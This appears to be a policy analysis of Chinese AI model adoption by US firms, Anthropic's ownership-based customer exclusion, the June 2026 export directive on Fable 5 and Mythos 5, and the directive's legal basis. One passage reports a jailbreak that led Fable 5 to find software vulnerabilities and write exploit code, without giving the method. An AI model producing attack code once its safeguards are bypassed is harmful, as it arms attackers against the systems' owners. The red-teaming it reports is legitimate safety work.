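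Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

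Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges.

The chairmen write that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. They see this as the start of a plan to make foreign companies dependent on cheap models and then charge them. A company that needs six months to replace a model is in a weak position to negotiate, but it can keep running the version it downloaded under the old licence while it looks for a replacement.

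The chairmen compare the use of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models, find out where Chinese models are in use and penalize developers for illicitly extracting capabilities from American models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Because these are selected examples, they can help explain why a business might adopt a Chinese model but can't establish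 how many have.

Other companies give similar reasons. In July 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs. For the same reason, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify had deployed models such as Qwen 3, Kimi 2.7 and GLM-5.2.

Neither spending nor usage figures give a reliable total. Ramp counts a company as a user of a developer's AI when the company pays that developer, so it would miss Airbnb's use of Qwen. OpenRouter, a model router on which Chinese models have grown quickly, attracts customers who are already comparing options, so its figures may not represent the wider market. Download counts are also unreliable, because one download might serve 80,000 exchanges a day while a thousand others go unused.

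This adoption could be due to price, openness or exclusion, and the cause affects which changes would win customers. If Anthropic halved its prices, Lindy might come back, but Airbnb might not, because it wanted a model it could customise and run on servers of its choice, and Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. An American open-weight model as good and as cheap as Qwen could win both companies as customers. Dropping Anthropic's ownership rule would give neither company a new reason to buy, because the rule never applied to them.

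The chairmen's second finding supports this reading. They attribute adoption to cost, customisation, near-frontier performance and the lack of a competitive American open-weight model, and don't list American refusals to sell among the causes. Exclusion could still have contributed indirectly, if revenue from customers refused by American companies helped Chinese developers improve the models that Airbnb then downloaded. But the sums are modest, and the chairmen argue that much of the improvement came from extracting capabilities from American models, to which they think Chinese developers had too much access.

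Falling prices could soon help test whether American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap or because they are open. According to Kharazian, the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month in the autumn of 2026. Customer service and support teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and he expects such work to rely on cheaper and faster models. Airbnb uses Qwen for this kind of work. If price is the main attraction, American companies should adopt Chinese models more slowly as American prices fall, but cheaper access to closed-weight models won't make much difference if openness matters more.

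### Sales after the June 2026 shutdown

Critics of exclusion expected the directive of June 12, 2026 to do more commercial damage than an ownership rule, because the directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the directive on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale on July 1.

Ramp's monthly figures are the best available measure of what American businesses did next. *7月美国AI消费* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on the July results, explains that they come from the bills of more than 70,000 companies. This is a small part of American business, and smaller firms are overrepresented. The May figures below are from Begeek, the July figures from *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026), and the October figures from Kharazian. The June and September figures are calculated from the monthly changes that 方 and Kharazian report.

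| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic gained customers in the month of the shutdown and the month after. This is good evidence that customers didn't leave in large numbers, but it can't rule out smaller effects. A company that moved half its spending to GPT would still count as an Anthropic customer, and one with a yearly contract couldn't leave in 19 days. Anthropic also kept selling its other models. According to figures that Willison reproduces, Ramp's customers spent 3.5 times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5 in July, after Fable 5 had returned, so most of them could probably manage without the two withdrawn models in June.

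OpenAI, the obvious American alternative, was limited too. Kitson reports that it scaled back the introduction of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a customer annoyed with Anthropic in June couldn't simply move to OpenAI's newest model.

Revenue followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38% across the shutdown, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, and growth slowed only afterwards. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion, August and September must have averaged about $5.7 billion each, an annual rate of $68 billion and only 5% above July's. A loss of trust could take a few months to affect sales, but Mowshowitz gives more ordinary explanations for the slowdown, including the quality of Anthropic's recent models, problems with data retention for Fable, and stronger competition from OpenAI.

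Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* cautions that annualised revenue is extrapolated from a short recent period, and that Anthropic may count sales through some cloud partners in full, while its peers deduct the partner's share. This accounting difference would affect comparisons with OpenAI more than comparisons of Anthropic's own revenue over time.

Fable 5 had a weak July, with spending at half or three-quarters of that on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on which report of Ramp's data one uses. The shutdown may not be the cause, because Anthropic changed Fable's price several times that month and GPT-5.6 Sol was cheaper. Customers who distrusted Anthropic's reliability would presumably have avoided its other models too, yet Anthropic earned more than any other model provider in July despite its higher prices, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic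 is the 'Apple of AI'*.

Ramp's figures cover only the United States, while the critics worried mainly about buyers abroad, whom the directive singled out. There seems to be only commentary on those buyers. In his article for CEPA, Lewis asserted that European and Asian customers were looking elsewhere, but gave no figures. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought foreign customers might move towards domestic models, though he added that Europe had no real alternative. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours, but it took them two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes a Deutsche Bank strategist who considered the restrictions bad news for American technology firms if they proved more than temporary.

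Investors seem to have treated the disruption as temporary. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast for Anthropic's value almost unchanged, at about $1.1 trillion, but gave more weight to very bad outcomes. Most of that extra weight disappeared when the department lifted the directive. But Kahn points out in *Fable and Mythos are back* (2026) that the government had still not made transparent rules for future releases. A Japanese carmaker choosing a supplier for the next five years has to consider the risk of another shutdown, and its decision may not affect any developer's revenue until 2027.

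### Cost, rivals and trust

There is good evidence that exclusion costs Anthropic little. Its sales grew so fast that it could lose several percent of them with little effect. Other sellers might lose much more. For example, if a software company in Singapore resells Claude and a third of its customers have Chinese owners, the same rule would eliminate a third of its Claude business, and it wouldn't have American banks waiting to replace those customers. OpenAI and Google could absorb the loss as easily as Anthropic did, so the cost alone doesn't explain why they have no published ownership test. They may doubt that the rule achieves anything, or they may want the customers Anthropic turns away.

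Whether exclusion helps Chinese rivals depends on how much of the refused demand reaches them and how much they can earn from it. Even $80 million a year could matter to a Chinese developer. The chairmen describe the leading ones as running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. But the $80 million estimate assumes that every refused customer switches to the more expensive of the two Chinese models and none goes to OpenAI. The real figure is probably much lower while other American sellers still serve these firms, and a sector-wide ban would raise it.

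The evidence for gains in trust is the weakest. Five months after Anthropic introduced the ownership rule, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that these actions could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The dispute with the Pentagon was about the military's use of Claude. It shows that refusing Chinese-owned customers didn't win Anthropic much goodwill when it disagreed with the government, though not that officials disliked the rule.

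The rule could appeal more to security-minded companies. A defence contractor or a bank might prefer a supplier that doesn't also serve Chinese-owned competitors, and foreign governments may have similar preferences. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers eight months after the rule took effect, but Ramp doesn't ask why they bought, and Claude's popularity for coding is a more likely reason than the rule. Better evidence of the rule's appeal would be tenders or contracts that require one like it, or a larger gain for Anthropic among defence contractors than among businesses such as restaurants.

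A developer that publicly promises to keep Chinese-owned firms out can also lose buyers' trust if those firms get access anyway. Buyers who chose Anthropic because of its rule had reason to feel misled in July 2026, when they read that Ant's employees had corporate Claude accounts. OpenAI faced less of this risk because it had promised less.

If Congress adopted the chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, American developers would gain some security-minded customers without having to win their trust. A contractor that now runs Qwen would need a replacement, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Because the proposal restricts only which models contractors may use, OpenAI could compete for that business while continuing to sell to Chinese-owned firms in Singapore.

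## How China and allied governments have responded

Allied governments worry mainly about the June 2026 directive, which restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models. A company that fears losing an American model can line up a second supplier, but a government has to think about every bank, hospital and power company in the country, and few governments have a frontier developer at home. China has started to control exports of its own models.

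### Access that another government can switch off

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argued in August 2026 that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can revoke that access. An official order can withdraw a model sold through an API at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. A bank's usual plans for a supplier's failure don't cover this, because the supplier is obeying the law and can't fix the problem. Buying through a large cloud company didn't protect customers in June, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and customers of every cloud platform lost the models at the same time.

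Frontier AI has been compared to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, which is good evidence that allies will spend heavily to avoid depending on a promise of access. But navigation satellites work for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so a country that wanted its own model would have to keep paying to replace it.

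The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If a frontier run costs $300 million today, then in two years a government could match today's model for under $40 million, but a new frontier run would cost about $1.7 billion. Most countries can therefore afford to train an old model but not a frontier one. A frontier run would also require researchers they don't have and a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws as much as 180 megawatts.

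Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper protections instead. A country can spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open-weight or licensed models in data centres it controls. Important organisations should have two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. They should also keep an open-weight model on their own machines and regularly practise switching to it. They need suitable hardware as well as the model file, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

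Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate standing assurances from Washington, including published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also want small countries to pool their computing power, train more specialists and keep spending on basic security, because most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software.

They acknowledge that the June shutdown may have been an aberration, since most customers had Fable 5 back within three weeks. But they argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it. One case can't establish this tendency, but most of their advice would also help a country whose supplier went bankrupt or raised its prices.

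### What governments have said and spent

After the directive, the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. This is the clearest official reaction Woodward and Rogoyski report.

Most of the spending they describe began before the directive. In February 2025, the European Union announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million investment phase in April 2026. A £1.1 billion British hardware plan, including £750 million for a national supercomputer planned for 2030, does date from June 2026. But officials would have needed months to prepare it, so the directive probably wasn't the reason for it.

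This money buys less independence than the totals suggest. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

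The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. To get American chips, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Washington can therefore use access to chips to get other governments to help exclude China, in addition to any restrictions American developers set in their own terms.

Some governments outside the American alliance system have moved closer to China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes WAICO, a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai that concentrates on infrastructure and skills in the Global South. Its 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracies. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, before Anthropic's ownership rule or the June directive, so the signatures aren't evidence of a reaction to either.

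MacCarthy (2026) predicts in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington will struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones might suddenly become unavailable. This is plausible, but it is a commentator's forecast rather than a government's decision.

### Whether ownership rules alarm allies

The French warning followed a restriction on all foreigners. The June directive's licence requirement covered a German ministry because it was foreign, but a rule about Chinese ownership would not have applied to it.

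The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 close allies preferential access to American chips, almost completely cut off countries under an arms embargo, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. Woodward and Rogoyski report strong criticism from allies subject to the cap. Those governments were objecting to limits on themselves, so their criticism is little evidence of whether they object to excluding China.

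An ownership rule could still cause disputes with an ally over particular companies. Suppose a Chinese group owns 70% of a carmaker that has its headquarters, factories and engineers in Sweden. Anthropic would exclude the carmaker, but the Swedish government may regard it as a large domestic employer. The dispute would be worse if the carmaker supplied the Swedish army, or if American law required all American developers to exclude it without exception. An ally might also resent having to enforce another country's definition of control when its own companies resell American models.

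But these disputes involve a small number of firms. Only a ban on all foreigners would give every allied government a reason to doubt its own supply. An ownership rule would come closer to having that effect if its threshold kept falling, and Washington's use of similar powers against allies in June also makes such doubt more likely.

### China's measures and proposals

MacCarthy writes that China has approved no American models for domestic use, although the authorities implicitly tolerated access through foreign proxies. China's newer measures concern what leaves the country and who may own it.

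| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Security assessment and filing for many AI services offered to the Chinese public | In force |
| April 2026 | Order to Meta to unwind its purchase of the start-up Manus | Government decision |
| July 2026 | Limits on overseas access to top models and on who may fund AI start-ups | Reported discussions |
| October 16, 2026 | Registration before exporting listed technologies | In force |
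| October 16, 2026 | Export bans and licences covering 23 AI technologies | Draft |

China's strongest action on foreign ownership is its order reversing Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Meta had already completed the roughly $2 billion purchase when China's state planning agency reversed it on national security grounds, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Manus had moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Like Anthropic, Beijing gave more weight to a company's Chinese connections than to its Singapore address, but Beijing wanted to keep the technology in Chinese hands, while Anthropic wants to keep its own out of them.

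In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to advanced models. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also considered treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed that Beijing had decided nothing, and said the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models.

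### The October draft

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates its main terms. A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
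- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a new model of that size would need a licence under the Chinese draft. K3 itself should not need one, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The third test matters most for competition, since it would cover even a small model that ranked near the top. The AI Diffusion Rule also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it covered only closed-weight models, while the Chinese draft includes new open-weight releases.

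The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on what China calls its "core data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover agents that serve national defence and core government work.

The model controls do not cover selling access, so a foreign customer could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. A company would need a licence to put the model itself on a server abroad. The ministry says some cases could get automatic licensing, including new open-source releases and models that a developer runs on its own overseas cloud. Judging by the name, approval would be routine, but the licensing step would still let Beijing block a release it disliked.

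The Chinese draft leaves access open and seems to control weights according to where they go, whereas Anthropic's rule refuses access because of ownership. A Singapore company with a Shenzhen parent could therefore be barred from buying Claude because of its ownership, and also need a licence to run the newest Chinese model on its own servers because they are outside China. It could still pay a Chinese developer for API access.

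Companies have had to register transfers of listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration is separate from licensing, and the licensing rules were still a draft when public comment closed on November 15. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December.

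### Retaliation or routine

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. Seventeen of the 40 additions concern solar power and biomedicine, which partly supports that claim. The ministry also wants to stop the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The two governments had set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents the month before, so the draft wasn't part of a general break in relations.

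American policy probably still had some influence. The Chinese discussions began in June, the same month as the directive, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the proposed controls mirror the directive. But FDD also cites Beijing's worry about the hacking abilities of Chinese developers' models. China might have wanted export controls for that reason even if Anthropic had sold to everyone.

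MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. Alibaba's own ban on Claude Code took effect on July 10. These instructions help Anthropic enforce its exclusion, since it doesn't have to detect engineers who obey them.

Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and that the new catalogue would stop them "cherry-picking" advanced work. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the Chinese government presumably doesn't object to Cui's argument, but the argument goes further than the ministry's own statement.

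### If both countries hold back their models

The case against American exclusion relies on refused customers finding other suppliers, and on Chinese developers using that business to win more customers abroad. A Chinese ban on foreign use of Chinese models would prevent that expansion abroad.

Suppose there are 100 software companies in Singapore, and American developers refuse the ten with Chinese owners. Those ten switch to Chinese models, and another 30 choose Chinese models because they are cheap. If Beijing then let only Chinese-owned firms keep the models, Chinese developers would drop from 40 customers to ten. They would still have the ten that American exclusion brought them, but they couldn't use those gains to compete for the other 90. American developers could raise prices, and the 30 companies would lose their protection against another shutdown like June's.

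The change would be gradual for companies that had already downloaded a Chinese model. Airbnb could keep running its copies of Qwen, but they would fall further behind newer models each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights as a national fallback because downloaded models keep working, but those models would also become outdated.

Washington could also cut off American buyers' access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports in July that it was considering restrictions. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to preserve access. OpenAI and Anthropic were telling policymakers the opposite that week. Both would gain customers if American companies had to give up Qwen and Kimi, so their security arguments deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's arguments for an ownership rule.

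Jamison thinks Chinese restrictions would be a mistake that the United States should exploit by selling more widely. He argues that China would lose both the users who help improve its models and its influence over countries that build on them. Luong thinks this help from users allows Chinese laboratories to stay near the frontier with limited computing power. These are strong reasons for Beijing not to close its models completely. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cautions that state support for open weights has been very important and may not continue.

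The October draft suggests that Beijing is trying to keep foreign users while gaining control over the weights. This could increase Chinese developers' revenue if customers who now download models for free had to pay for API access to the newest version. If American sellers also refused those customers, the Chinese developers could charge more.

Some customers would not accept the change. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers may be unwilling to send its data to a Chinese company, and might choose an American model or keep an old copy of Qwen instead. Chinese developers would also need more chips to serve the customers who accepted. If Beijing approves new open-weight releases as routinely as the draft implies, few customers will have to decide whether to accept the change.

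## Whether export law reaches access to a model

China's draft catalogue would control model weights but not access through an API. American export law made much the same distinction until June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied controls to access in a letter to a single company. No court has ruled on whether the department had the power to do this. Under existing law, it can turn Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned customers into an export control only if selling a model's answers counts as an export.

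### The opinions on hosted software

The older position comes from replies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to companies asking how the rules applied to them. In October 2008, one company asked about grid and cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines. BIS replied the following January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). According to a lawyer's summary of the opinions (DeButts, 2014), BIS considered providing computing capacity a service outside the EAR, as long as the seller didn't export controlled software or technology.

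If there was an export at all, the exporter was the customer rather than the cloud provider. If an engineering firm in Texas stores controlled drawings on a rented server in Ireland, for example, the firm is responsible for the transfer and the server's owner is not. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) described this reasoning as an odd fit with the normal idea of an exporter. But BIS extended it in January 2011, when it decided that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export if a foreign administrator screens customers' controlled data as part of the job.

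The November 2014 opinion covers the case most similar to using an AI model. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) considered a "cloud-based storefront", where customers use all of a program's features on the seller's servers and never download it, and again found no export. A customer who sends Claude a prompt is in much the same position.

Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. In 2009 BIS was considering customers who supplied their own data, so the output they received was largely theirs already. A model's answer can contain something the customer never had, such as working code for an attack. The opinions strongly support the view that using a hosted program is not an export, but BIS didn't write them with that kind of answer in mind.

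### The short life of the control on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule instead controlled the model files, by adding entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Performing that many operations would take about 116 days on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

This entry would have treated copying a large model's weights to a server in Frankfurt as a controlled export, but not sending a customer there an answer from a server in Virginia.

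The department stopped enforcing the rule on May 13, 2025, but Morrison Foerster notes that the formal rescission came only on November 19, 2026. Many accounts describe the 2025 decision as a repeal. The entry was still part of the regulations in June 2026, but the department neither enforced it nor relied on it. Chris McGuire noted in an interview with ChinaTalk that the administration had declined to enforce its predecessor's control on models and then introduced one of its own. For 18 days in June, a Canadian needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question, while the department wasn't enforcing its rule on exporting the files of any other developer's model.

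Even with the entry gone, a developer may need a licence to export weights because of who will receive them or how the recipient will use them.

### June 2026

On June 2, the president signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' hacking abilities before release. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

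A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable that bypassed some of them. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

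Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the terms quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide that night. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

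Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26 quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed, so Anthropic's foreign engineers still needed a licence to work with it, even though it was the version with more safeguards.

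On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the arrangement a short-term step and hoped for broader release within weeks. A request has the same effect as an order on a customer outside the group, but because it imposes no licence requirement, the customer has much less to challenge in court.

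The department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. Anthropic announced the decision, and Lutnick confirmed it on X (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research.

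### Documented facts and a single-source report

The wording of the two letters is on record because reporters saw copies, but the reasons behind them are less certain. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

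Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the exploit demonstration that Fable had produced in Amazon's report. It found that every model it tested could, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, withholding Fable did not keep this technique from Chinese hackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product and tested only the reported technique, so the result doesn't rule out that Mythos 5 had unusual abilities worth controlling.

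Some reporting suggested a different explanation, that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill or reverse-engineer it. Hoefer cautions that this claim rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in the June 26 letter, but the term is common in export licensing and doesn't confirm the claim.

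The report remains unconfirmed, but it would matter legally if true. One of the two provisions Lutnick invoked concerns military intelligence in countries such as China, and a Chinese intrusion would give him a much better reason for using it than a jailbreak found at Amazon.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817), the 2018 statute behind the EAR. It lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and frontier AI is a natural candidate. But the statute also calls for the government to identify such technologies through an interagency process with a public comment period, and the public first learned of this control when Anthropic announced it.

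The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or serve their purposes.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent private letters like this one to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. This letter was new because it covered every foreigner in the world. Lawyers have objected to each step of the reasoning that Lutnick needed.

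### Is a model "technology"?

In export law, technology means information, such as the drawings for a jet engine, that is needed to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick didn't identify the items for which Fable and Mythos are supposed to be necessary. The EAR's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word was probably not meant to cover models like Claude.

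Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for the definition, but ordinary users never receive them. A control limited to the weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer might itself be technology, for example if it explains how to build a hacking tool that export rules cover. According to another article in Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate controlled technical information. An advantage of Rozenshtein's theory is that the user plainly receives the answer.

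This theory doesn't fit the June letter well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models, without mentioning particular answers. The theory would also justify much less than he ordered. A German bank that asks for a contract summary receives nothing on any control list, so a control on dangerous answers would not have affected most of Anthropic's foreign business, unless the filters were so poor that only a complete ban could stop those answers. Whether the filters were that poor is a factual question, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about it.

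### Does an answer "release" the model?

Export law applies to a foreigner's access inside the United States only if technology or source code is released to them. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable sees neither its weights nor its source code. *Harvard Law Review* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange with the model as a release.

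The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a customer trains a rival model on Claude's answers. If this is possible, the answers do reveal some of the technology, and Anthropic itself has been among the most vocal in warning about it.

*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing a model to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't matter there, it is hard to see why it should matter for a model. This is a good argument about foreigners in the United States, but it doesn't extend to foreigners abroad, because sending object code to another country can be an export. For them, the objection to treating access as an export has to be the older one from the advisory opinions, that the program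 never left the server.

Copying a model through distillation also takes thousands of answers. Concern about copying is therefore a poor reason to stop a Canadian programmer from sending one prompt, though it could support a limit on bulk use or a licence requirement for customers who develop AI.

*Harvard Law Review* mentions that Anthropic might defend itself using the exception for software already available to the public. The government might reply that this defence is weak because Anthropic never published the model's weights and its terms restrict resale. But the government would then be arguing that customers received the model for the purpose of the licence requirement and not for the purpose of the exception.

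### Military intelligence and every foreigner

Section 744.22 lists a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to require licences for German, Canadian and Japanese nationals. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for extending the section to every foreign person regardless of country or use.

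The department could try to fill the gap by citing the risk of diversion, since people in China do use Claude through accounts in other countries. But citizenship is a poor guide to who will pass access on. American citizens, whom the letter did not cover, can lend out an account just as easily.

A letter about Chinese-owned customers alone would have avoided most of this objection, since China is one of the countries that section 744.22 covers. The department would still have had to connect ownership with military intelligence, which is easier for a defence supplier than for a games studio. It would also have faced the same trouble over "technology" and "release", so the narrower order would not have settled whether access to a model is an export.

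Other laws don't easily solve the problem. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but the emergency powers behind them have an exception for "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to *Harvard Law Review*, this legal basis is even weaker than the one Lutnick chose. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a holding category for items it has not yet classified, with technical thresholds that apply to all developers. Companies would then know which models the government worries about, but the control wouldn't make an API request count as a release.

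### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut those developers off even if Anthropic had managed to keep Fable running for Americans.

Legion asked the federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). It also raised the exception for informational materials.

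The case ended before any judge could decide these points. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion", but Legion had little left to ask a court for once it had access again.

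This could easily happen again. The department can impose a control by letter and withdraw it within weeks, while a lawsuit over a disputed statute usually takes months. Anthropic had the most at stake and knew the facts best, and it chose to negotiate. Other developers would have the same incentive, since they would lose sales of their best model while the case was in court. The legality of the June directive may therefore stay unsettled until the government keeps such a control in place long enough that someone has to challenge it in court.

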